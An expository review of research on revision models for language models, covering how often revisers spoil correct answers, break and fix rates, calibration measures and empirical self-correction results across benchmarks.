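# Teaching revision models when to leave an answer unchanged

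## Revision models and the option of leaving an answer unchanged

A revision model, or reviser, is a language model that takes an existing piece of work, called the draft, and returns either a changed version or the same work. The draft may have been written by a person, another model or the reviser itself. If the question is 17 × 24, a good reviser corrects a draft answer of 398 to 408, and returns 408 again if the draft already gives it. Returning a draft with no meaningful change is called a no-op. Many revisers handle correct drafts badly because their instructions, training examples or rewards treat a change as the expected result.

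A critic judges a draft and reports its faults, but may not fix them. For example, if a paragraph dates the first Moon landing to 1968, a critic points out that Apollo 11 landed in July 1969 and leaves the paragraph unchanged. A refinement loop repeats criticism and revision for several rounds. For example, a user reports that a program crashes on empty files. A model writes a patch, a critic notes that the patch still fails on files with only blank lines, and a reviser amends it. The critic then finds no more faults, and the loop stops.

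*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues, compares the model that wrote the draft to a patient and the critic to a doctor, with the reviser supplying the treatment. In the survey's notation, a critic maps a task x and a draft ŷ to feedback c, which can be as little as "good" or "bad". The reviser then maps x, ŷ and c to a new output. The notation allows the new output to be ŷ itself, but the survey describes the reviser as a model that "learns to repair an output", which presupposes that the output needs repair.

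### Where revision is in use

Mathematical proof is one of the most active areas. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) presents a loop for solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A model writes a proof and tries once to improve it. A critic then lists critical errors and gaps in justification, an optional step deletes unfounded complaints, and the model revises. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes the critic five times out of five. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems this way, whereas picking the best of 32 single attempts had scored between 21% and 38%.

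Newer systems have the same basic structure. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, whose critic passes correct solutions straight to the output, sends those that need minor fixes to a reviser, and returns critically flawed ones to the start. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) covers Rethlas, which repeats its loop until the critic reports no critical errors and no gaps. Its critic starts afresh each round and sees the proof and its references, but not the reasoning that produced them. In all of these systems the critic decides when revision ends, so a critic that finds fault with a sound proof sends it back for unnecessary repairs.

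Revision models can also produce training data. For *HelpSteer3*, a project at the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write feedback on chatbot answers and another to edit the answers using that feedback. They ran about 22,600 user requests through the system and trained other models on the edited answers. The score of the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from 18.3 to 55.5 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Models trained this way can pick up the editing model's habits, good or bad.

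A third use is helping people check work they could not check well alone. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes an early version of this idea, in which a model points out flaws and a person makes the judgement, because confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained such a critic at OpenAI to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

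Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 a successor was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. They chose to let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many.

### The model's own judgement and outside evidence

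Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, coined the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model reconsidering its answer using only its own abilities. Intrinsic revision extends this idea to any draft; the model receives only the question, the draft and an instruction to look again. Revision with outside evidence adds something the model did not supply, such as a test result, a search result or a person's comment. Huang and colleagues also count feedback from a second model as external, but this is weaker evidence than a failing test because the second model may share the first one's mistakes.

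The distinction matters because outside evidence can settle whether to revise at all. Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the experimenters' use of an answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision. The experimenters used the key only to decide which answers to leave unchanged, and this made a difference of almost ten percentage points.

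These models date from 2023, and newer ones behave differently from task to task, but the diagnosis has held up fairly well. Ryo Kamoi of Penn State University, who surveyed this research with colleagues, says in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Communications of the ACM) that a model must detect an error before it can correct it, and that detection is the bottleneck. Kamoi and colleagues also found in their survey that external tools typically help.

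### Four outcomes

An answer can be right or wrong before revision and right or wrong after it, which gives four outcomes. Zhang (2026, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*) counted these outcomes for a range of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table shows the counts for one of them, Llama-3.1-70B, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

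| Outcome | Example: 17 × 24 | Llama-3.1-70B, 3,270 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right stays right | 408 → 408 | 2,762 |
| Right becomes wrong | 408 → 398 | 159 |
| Wrong becomes right | 398 → 408 | 122 |
| Wrong stays wrong | 398 → 398, or 398 → 418 | 227 |

Only the two middle outcomes change the score. Here they nearly cancel, because revision changed the correctness of 281 answers but left the model with only 37 fewer correct answers, a loss of 1.1 percentage points. A reviser that changes very few answers could have the same small loss as one that repairs and spoils many, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish them. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) uses the same four outcomes for mathematics and reports the middle two as rates. "Damage" is the share of correct drafts that revision makes wrong, and "repair" is the share of wrong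 drafts that it corrects.

The outcomes are based on correctness, not wording. A reviser that replaces a clear, accurate paragraph with a longer accurate one has kept the draft correct but has not left it unchanged. This is over-editing, which means changing more of a draft than its faults require. It hardly matters for a sum, but in a contract or a large program, someone has to read the new version to check whether anything important changed.

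### Keeping a draft and declining to answer

In a no-op, the reviser endorses the draft by returning it unchanged. Abstention, from here on, means giving no answer. Asked to review "408", a reviser that keeps the draft returns 408, while one that abstains returns something like "I cannot tell". If 408 is right, only the first reviser gives the user the right answer. Aletheia's critic can pass a solution through unchanged, and the agent can also abstain by admitting that it failed to solve the problem. Luong and Mirrokni say that the ability to admit failure made researchers' work more efficient.

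Research on coding agents (models that edit software with little supervision) uses "abstain" differently. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) count an agent as abstaining when its patch makes no meaningful change to the code, ignoring edits to comments, documentation and tests. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) defines a stricter "clean abstain" as an empty patch and distinguishes it from runs in which the agent used up its steps without deciding. Both kinds of abstention count as no-ops in this report.

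The software around a model can also produce a no-op. In one of Zhang's runs, a small model, OLMo-3-7B, had to answer KEEP or CHANGE for 1,319 word problems. The same 533 answers were right before and after revision. The model answered KEEP 869 times, and a default rule supplied another 432. So about a third of that stability came from the rule and is little evidence of the model's judgement.

### How training shapes a reviser

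Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs, adjusting its parameters to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable. The scorer is often a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons of outputs to predict which ones people prefer.

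Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It keeps training stable, but it also tends to preserve the reference model's habits, including any habit of editing every answer.

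Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it assigns 80% confidence are right. A poorly calibrated reviser has little basis for deciding whether a draft is good enough to keep.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the NVIDIA editor on human edits of about 14,500 answers. The resulting model returned roughly 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. The researchers suspect it learned to copy because human editors keep most of the original text, so copying the draft gets most of the words right. They then trained a reward model on pairs in which a good edit beat either a bad edit or no edit, and applied reinforcement learning, which eliminated the copying.

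Wang and colleagues left answers that most annotators rated perfectly helpful out of the editing data, because editors could not meaningfully improve them. In the comparisons that trained the reward model, an unchanged draft was always the less preferred response. This design is sensible for an editing model that only sees flawed drafts with specific complaints attached, but it gives the model no examples of drafts it should keep.

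### Action bias and its opposite

Action bias is a tendency to act when doing nothing would be at least as good. For a reviser, it means making a change when none is needed. The term comes from the study of human decisions, and its best-known example is from football. In *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers*, Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007) analysed 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. Goalkeepers stayed in the centre of the goal for only 6.3% of the kicks. They saved 33.3% of kicks when they stayed in the centre, compared with 14.2% when they jumped left and 12.6% when they jumped right.

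Bar-Eli and colleagues explain this with norm theory, which holds that a bad result feels worse when it follows unusual behaviour. Psychologists had mostly documented the opposite, an omission bias in favour of inaction, because doing nothing is usually normal. But goalkeepers normally jump. A survey of 32 professionals gave this explanation some support. Of the 15 whose answers allowed a comparison, 11 said they would feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still than after jumping.

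The football result is open to dispute. The 33.3% figure is based on only 18 kicks, and Bar-Eli and colleagues themselves note that kickers would aim for the sides if goalkeepers always stayed put. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009), from the sociology institute of LMU Munich, treats the penalty as a game between two players who respond to each other. It adds data on 1,043 kicks from the German Bundesliga and concludes that goalkeepers choose close to optimally. This objection does not apply to revisers, since a draft does not adapt to whoever is revising it. The explanation from regret does not obviously apply to them either. Gloaguen and colleagues, who use the term for coding agents that edit programs in which the reported bug is already gone, attribute the bias to reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change.

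The opposite failure is passivity, leaving a draft alone when it is wrong. A remedy that only discourages changes can look successful when tested on correct drafts, yet make the reviser useless, because a reviser that returns every draft unchanged never repairs a wrong answer. Gloaguen and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they told agents to check first whether the bug was still there, and to stop if it was gone. The agents made fewer needless edits, but they also more often left programs unchanged when an earlier patch had failed to fix them.

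## Measuring whether a reviser damages good answers

A test of a reviser has to detect both action bias and passivity, so it needs some drafts that should stay as they are and some that should change. Running it before training shows which fault the reviser has, and running it again afterward shows whether training fixed that fault and whether it caused the opposite one.

1. Write down a rule for what counts as right. Fix the reviser's model, instruction and reply length, and the method of reading its final answer.
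2. Collect drafts that are right, drafts that are wrong, and drafts in which someone has repaired only part of the fault.
3. Shuffle them and give the reviser each one with the same instruction and no hint of which kind it is.
4. Apply the rule to the returned versions and count the four outcomes.
5. Compute the break rate, the fix rate and the net gain.
6. Compare the result with the do-nothing baseline, the score from returning every draft unchanged.

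The break rate, b, is the share of right drafts that revision spoils (the "damage" rate mentioned earlier), and the fix rate, f, is the share of wrong drafts that it corrects ("repair"). If a is the share of drafts that were right to begin with, the do-nothing baseline is simply a, and the net gain over it is

net gain = (1 − a) × f − a × b.

The first term is what the reviser adds by repairing wrong drafts, and the second is what it loses by spoiling right ones.

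Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, sets four conditions for measuring whether a reviser damages good answers. The items must be the same before and after, one yes-or-no rule must apply to both versions, the revision step must be fully specified, and both checks must measure the same thing. The last condition excludes a critic that only gives verdicts, because its approval of an answer doesn't mean the answer is right. The measured rates apply to the whole set-up and can depend on what the reviser sees. When Reitich had the model Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28. It broke 100 when the same request also included material from a second model.

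Partly repaired drafts count as wrong under a yes-or-no rule, but their results should be reported separately, because a reviser may take signs of earlier work as proof that the work is finished. Gloaguen and colleagues made partly repaired programs by applying a weaker model's failed patches, and tested them alongside untouched and fully fixed ones.

The draft's apparent author also matters. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Test drafts should therefore be presented to the reviser as they will be in use. The drafts for the test after training should be fixed in advance and absent from the training data. If the newly trained model writes its own drafts, *a* changes along with *b*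 and *f*, and the two net gains are no longer comparable.

### A worked example

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions, criticise their own answers and then revise them. One test was the multiple-choice part of BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard), a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The models never saw the correct answers. The instructions for the criticism step told them not to assume the answer was either right or wrong, and to write "No errors found" if it was sound. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, converted from percentages to counts out of 400 questions.

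| Outcome | Share of all questions | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right stays right | 21.75% | 87 |
| Right becomes wrong | 13.25% | 53 |
| Wrong becomes right | 12.75% | 51 |
| Wrong stays wrong | 52.25% | 209 |

Before revision, 87 + 53 = 140 answers were right, so the do-nothing baseline is 35.0%. After revision, 87 + 51 = 138 were right, or 34.5%. The net gain is −0.5 percentage points, or two fewer right answers.

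The reviser made 53 of 140 right answers wrong, a break rate of 38%, and corrected 51 of 260 wrong answers, a fix rate of 20%. The overall score hardly moved because the two counts are nearly equal.

Stav and colleagues checked changes in accuracy with McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose correctness changed. If revision did as much good as harm, those 104 items should split about evenly, and they split 53 to 51. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −5.5 to +4.5 points for the net gain, so we can't tell from these data whether revision helped or hurt accuracy overall. But it did spoil many right answers, since the interval for the break rate runs from about 30% to 46%.

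Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to lose on a second try. If Haiku's second answer had been unrelated to its first, about 34.5% of right drafts would have stayed right and 34.5% of wrong drafts would have become right. The actual figures were 62% and 20%, so the draft influenced the second answer, but Haiku still lost 38% of its right answers.

Revision can also spoil correct answers while greatly improving overall accuracy. Zhang found that revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 25.5 points but spoiled 44 of the 230 answers that were originally correct, a break rate of 19.1%. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in speech transcription in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*. Gemini 2.5 Flash spoiled 12.8% of its error-free transcripts of medical dictation when it revised from the text alone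 and 2.3% when it also had the recording, though the overall word error rates of the two versions differed by less than a tenth of a point.

### Confidence Level and Critique Score

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, describe the same behaviour with two other measures. The Confidence Level (CL) is the probability that a correct answer stays correct after revision, and the Critique Score (CS) is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. CL therefore equals 1 − b, and CS equals the fix rate, f.

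Yang and colleagues show that accuracy after revision is a weighted sum of the two:

accuracy after = a × CL + (1 − a) × CS.

For Haiku this gives 0.35 × 0.621 + 0.65 × 0.196 = 0.345, the 34.5% in the worked example. Substituting 1 − b for CL and f for CS, then subtracting a, gives the net-gain formula above.

Models often answer the same question differently on different tries, so Yang and colleagues sampled each open-ended question ten times for open-weight models and three times for the others. The measures stabilized after about three samples. Pooling the samples and counting the four outcomes gives the same CL and CS.

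The name "Confidence Level" can mislead because CL does not measure a model's stated confidence. A program that copies every draft has a CL of 100% and a CS of zero. Yang and colleagues also propose an overall measure, the Relative Self-correction Score, which adjusts for starting accuracy and equals 0.5 when accuracy does not change. Haiku's result works out to 0.49, which, like the net gain, does not reveal the 53 spoiled answers.

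### Testing whether the choice to keep is calibrated

Break and fix rates measure what a reviser did, but a tester can also check whether it can tell which drafts should be kept. Before revision, the tester asks the reviser how likely each draft is to be right, then groups the drafts by the probability it gave and counts how many in each group were right. The results form a reliability table like this one, which uses invented numbers for 200 drafts, half of them right.

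| Stated confidence | Drafts | Right | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 70% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 20% |

This reviser is overconfident in every row, by 20, 30 and 30 points. Averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of drafts in each row, gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 25 points. Real models can be similarly overconfident. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model was right 70% of the time when it gave 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it gave 75%.

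AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right draft has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. The right draft has higher confidence in 5,700 of them and ties in 3,100, so AUROC is (5,700 + 1,550)/10,000, or about 0.73. AUROC directly measures self-knowledge, meaning how well a model's own signals separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

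A reviser can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Relabelling the three rows as 70%, 40% and 20% would bring the calibration error to zero and leave AUROC unchanged. Stating 50% for every draft would also bring the error to zero, but AUROC would fall to 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this problem. *System Switch* (2026) found a similar mismatch among five models with accuracies between 54% and 60%. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and the best-calibrated models ranked only in the middle on AUROC.

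Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployed systems, because it doesn't measure whether confidence scores match how often answers are right. For a reviser, AUROC arguably matters more, because it measures how well the scores separate right drafts from wrong ones. A tester can correct inflated scores or move the cut-off for keeping a draft, but no cut-off helps if right and wrong drafts get the same scores. Calibration matters once the cut-off is a particular probability, such as the break-even confidence, above which revising a draft lowers expected accuracy.

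Even a useful signal may have little effect on what the reviser does, so the reliability table should have another column for the share of drafts kept in each row. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B about 7,200 trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, but when it then judged its own answers, it confirmed 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found the opposite problem in a small model, Qwen3-4B. When a simulated user doubted its answers without giving a reason, the model abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned at least 90% confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) studies models that could decline to answer. As the penalty for wrong answers rose, their confidence remained as informative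 as before, but they did not use it to decide whether to answer.

A model's doubt about its draft is also a poor guide to whether revision will help. Kumaran and colleagues could not predict which of Gemma's changes to wrong answers would succeed, even when they combined its stated confidence with its output probabilities. The AUROC was 0.475, about the same as guessing.

### Different shares of right drafts

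A test set rarely has the same share of right drafts as the work a reviser will meet in use. The net-gain formula shows what would happen with a different mix if b and f stayed the same. With Haiku's rates from the worked example, the results would be:

| Right before revision | Right after revision | Net gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 28.1% | +8.1 |
| 35% | 34.5% | −0.5 |
| 50% | 40.9% | −9.1 |
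| 80% | 53.6% | −26.4 |
| 95% | 60.0% | −35.0 |

The same reviser would clearly help very poor drafts and badly damage good ones. Reitich expresses this as a requirement on the fix rate f, the share of wrong drafts the reviser corrects, relative to b, the share of right drafts it makes wrong. For revision to raise accuracy, f must be more than three times b when 75% of drafts are right, and more than nineteen times b when 95% are right.

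The chance that a confirmed answer is right also depends on how accurate the drafts are. Gemma's drafts were right 75.5% of the time, and the ones it confirmed were right about 82% of the time. If only 35% of its drafts had been right, and its rates of confirming right drafts and wrong drafts had each stayed the same, about 44% of the confirmed ones would have been right.

These recalculations assume that the rates stay the same when the mix changes, but they may not. Revisers are probably less likely to break right answers to easy questions than to hard ones, so Haiku's break rate on easy work could be well below 38%. Reitich tested the assumption on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity. Using one pair of rates for all levels predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 points when the mix stayed the same. When the new set contained only one level, the error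 rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points. A sensible design is to include plenty of right and wrong drafts at each level of difficulty, measure b and f within each level, and weight the results to match the expected workload.

### Pitfalls

When an answer key decides which answers to revise, as in some of the tests that Huang and colleagues examined, the break rate is zero by design. Reitich reworked their results for GPT-4, which first got 191 of 200 GSM8K problems right. With the key, four repairs raised the score to 195. Without it, the score fell to 183, which could mean anything from 8 answers broken and none fixed to 17 broken and all nine wrong answers fixed. The break rate could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 9%, and the fix rate anywhere from zero to 100%, so testers should record the outcome for each item.

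Leaks can be subtler, such as an instruction to "find the mistake" that appears only with wrong drafts. Test results or search results are fair to include if the reviser will also have them when deployed.

Lee found that software for extracting the chosen letter from a written reply often extracted an option the model had only mentioned while reasoning, so Lee read the final choice from the model's probabilities for each letter instead. The rule for applying a revision also affects the measured score. In one of Zhang's GSM8K runs, Olmo-3.1-32B started at 47.5%. It scored 48.6% when a KEEP or CHANGE verdict decided whether its new answer counted, and 26.8% when Zhang scored the new answers directly.

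The evaluation also needs a rule for missing answers. Zhang counts them as wrong, while Stav and colleagues exclude questions the model didn't answer.

A short reply limit can reverse the result. When Lee allowed Qwen3-4B only 96 tokens (word fragments) to respond to the doubting user, its fix rate was 12.3% and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which was within the margin of error. With 1,024 tokens, the fix rate was 43.2% and accuracy rose by 5.7 points, even though the break rate also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. The test should allow the same reply length as the deployed system.

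Kudryavtsev and colleagues' break rates include changes that affect only spelling. Their scoring counts "post operative" as an error where the reference transcript has "postoperative", although no reader would be misled. In another case the model changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", which is a real error. A test should record separately whether the wording changed and whether the answer became wrong.

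A harmful change can also leave the score untouched. In one transcript, the reviser changed the garbled drug name "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin", a real drug but the wrong one. Both versions count as wrong, but the second is much easier to mistake for a correct transcript.

**Percentages of the wrong total.** Haiku spoiled 13.25% of all BBEH questions but 38% of those it had answered correctly. Figures based on all items can even reverse a comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it spoiled only 8.5% of all items, but just 11% of its first answers had been right, so the break rate was 77%. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also calculates its rates over all answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) avoids the problem by separating right and wrong responses before revising them. Names are no guide to which total a work uses:

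| Work | Right becomes wrong | Wrong becomes right | Percentage of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang | HarmRate | RecoveryRate | right or wrong drafts |
| Reitich | corruption rate | correction rate | right or wrong drafts |
| Lee | cave rate | correction rate | right or wrong drafts |
| *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* | misjudgment rate | correction rate | right or wrong drafts |
| Stav and colleagues | C2W | W2C | all items |
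| *Refining Over Resampling* | correct-to-wrong flip rate | wrong-to-correct flip rate | all items |

Small samples make break rates and fix rates imprecise. With 200 items, Gloaguen and colleagues' 95% intervals extend about seven percentage points either side of the measured rate. The precision of a break rate depends on how many drafts were right, and that of a fix rate on how many were wrong. A strong model may leave very few wrong drafts to test. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), DeepSeek produced only 30 wrong solutions and corrected five of them, a fix rate of 17% with a 95% interval from 6% to 35%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many drafts. Even a reviser that spoils none of 200 right drafts could have a true break rate of around 1.5%.

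Li's test used only wrong solutions, so it could measure repairs but not damage. GPT-3.5 got 168 of 500 problems wrong, and up to three rounds of reflection corrected 114 of them. Li did not put the other 332 solutions, which were right, through the same rounds. If reflection had spoiled more than 114 of those (just over 34%), users would have been better off with the first answers. A test set with only right drafts would measure damage but could not show whether a reviser leaves wrong answers unchanged.

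## How often models spoil right answers when asked to reconsider

Questions with a single checkable answer give the clearest evidence of damage, because no one has to judge whether a change was an improvement. In 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated published self-correction experiments with and without the answer key. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. The questions came from GSM8K, from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles.

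With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4's rose from 49% to 59% on HotpotQA. Without it, every model was less accurate after two rounds of revision than before, on every test.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
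| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by 37.7 points in the first round of revision, so it must have spoiled about half of its right answers, and more if it also repaired some wrong ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to the test's wrong options, which often look relevant, so a request to reconsider can push the model towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, but when it changed an answer, it spoiled a right one more often than it repaired a wrong one. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell with all three wordings of the request, from 84% to between 74.5% and 81.5% after one round.

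Unequal comparisons, as well as answer keys, had inflated earlier gains. Some studies gave the revising system more attempts than the system they compared it with. When three copies of a model debated GSM8K problems, producing nine responses in all, they scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Another study, which used a writing test, put useful details in the request for revision but not in the original instruction. Revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. Drafts written from a fuller first instruction scored 81.8, and revising them lowered the score to 75.1.

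### Newer models

More recent results are better on average. Stav and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks: BBEH, Humanity's Last Exam, three word games and SAT. Solving a SAT problem means finding values for variables that satisfy every clause in a logical formula, where a clause might be "x1 is true or x3 is false". When the five models' results were pooled, revision significantly improved scores on all six benchmarks and removed about two-thirds of the errors on SAT.

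No model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of all SAT problems, but the figure reached 13.25% on the other two question sets. The table converts these results into break rates.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 6% | 24% | 35% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 24% | 38% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | under 1% | 7% | 8% | 63% |
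| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | under 1% | 25% | 23% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro or 2.5 Pro) | 0% | under 1% | 3% | 27% |

Break rates on Humanity's Last Exam were very high, but every model's score still rose. DeepSeek lost 17 of its 27 right answers but corrected 30 of its 173 wrong ones. Many of the original 27 right answers were probably lucky guesses. Gemini Pro, the strongest of the five models, spoiled the smallest share of its right answers on the two BBEH tests and Humanity's Last Exam, though it had less room to improve.

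Part of the SAT gain may come from the instructions, because the revision prompt gave a clause-by-clause checking procedure that the first prompt lacked. Huang and colleagues had warned about this kind of difference. Stav and colleagues say they checked that their revision prompts added no new information about the task. They did not compare revision with a majority vote over several fresh attempts, so some of the gains may come from trying again. Neither objection explains the low break rate on SAT.

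In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It changed far fewer of its moves in Hangman (2.1%) and Wordle (30.3%). Frequent changes did not always lower scores in Codenames, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

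*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, which introduced the CorrectBench benchmark in October 2025, also reports gains that depend heavily on the task. Averaged across several methods and models, revision added 12.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 0.2 points on CommonSenseQA. These averages exclude the worst-performing method. Weak first prompts may explain part of the GPQA gain, since the average first-answer score was only 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the test's usual four options.

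The benchmark also gives fix and break rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions from the three hardest sets. With Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers questions that check its own draft, it fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. With RARR, which looks up evidence, it fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. At the Chain-of-Verification rates, revision raises accuracy if fewer than about 84% of the drafts are right.

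### Repair without detection

A model can repair an answer without recognising that it was wrong. Li tested the two abilities separately on wrong solutions to GSM8K problems:

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected in one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 57% | 17% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many solutions as it identified as wrong, presumably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even when the model hasn't detected an error. This complicates Kamoi's view that detection is the bottleneck. But Li gave the models only wrong solutions to judge, so GPT-3.5's 82% detection rate may partly reflect a tendency to label any solution wrong.

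Li also told each model that the error was in the step the model itself had guessed. The share of solutions corrected fell to 15% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Claude, while DeepSeek corrected eight solutions instead of five. Li suggests that the errors stronger models still make are harder to correct because they come from misunderstanding the problem rather than from arithmetic. This is plausible, but it rests on only 30 DeepSeek errors, and the models classified their own mistakes.

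Many current models also revise while they reason, before they give any answer. In a pilot study for *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) gave 500 competition mathematics problems to four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and compared the answers before and after each revision. Over 90% of revisions did not change whether the answer was right.

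Han and colleagues conclude that errors rarely trigger these revisions and that most of the effort is repetitive confirmation. The 90% figure alone doesn't establish that, because a model that is usually right will mostly confirm right answers even if it checks well. It does suggest that revision inside the reasoning wastes effort more often than it spoils answers. In the same work, a separate request to revise did more harm to the small conventional models. Llama-3.1-8B's average score over eight benchmarks fell from 24.7% to 8.6% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 43.6% to 38.4%, while Qwen2.5-3B's hardly changed.

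### Wavering and prompt bias

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why models abandon right answers. They asked nine models yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, then told them: "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell for every model. DeepSeek-R1 spoiled 7.9% of its right answers, GPT-4o 11.3%, o1-preview 13.2%, GPT-3.5 34.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 58.8%.

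On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always corrects it, so comparing the fix rate with the share of right answers changed shows how selective the changes were. The published accuracies imply that Llama-3.1-8B changed about 67% of its wrong answers, compared with the 59% of right answers it changed, so its changes depended little on whether the answer was right. GPT-4o was more selective, changing about 29% of its wrong answers and 11% of its right ones.

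Over ten rounds of requests to reconsider, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of questions. Zhang and colleagues also applied a tuned lens, which estimates a model's leading answer at each internal layer, to the Llama models. The leading answer switched more often during reconsideration (14.1%) than during the first response (8.3%). In Llama-3-8B, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." produced very similar patterns, so the model seems to have processed the neutral question much like a denial.

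The researchers removed parts of the conversation and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed, to find which words influenced it most. The request to reconsider tended to have the most influence when a model abandoned a right answer, while the original question did when the model kept it. They call this prompt bias, and they tried a simple remedy, repeating the question after the request. GPT-4o then spoiled 6.0% of its right answers instead of 11.3%, and GPT-3.5 spoiled 23.1% instead of 34.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B still spoiled 52.8%.

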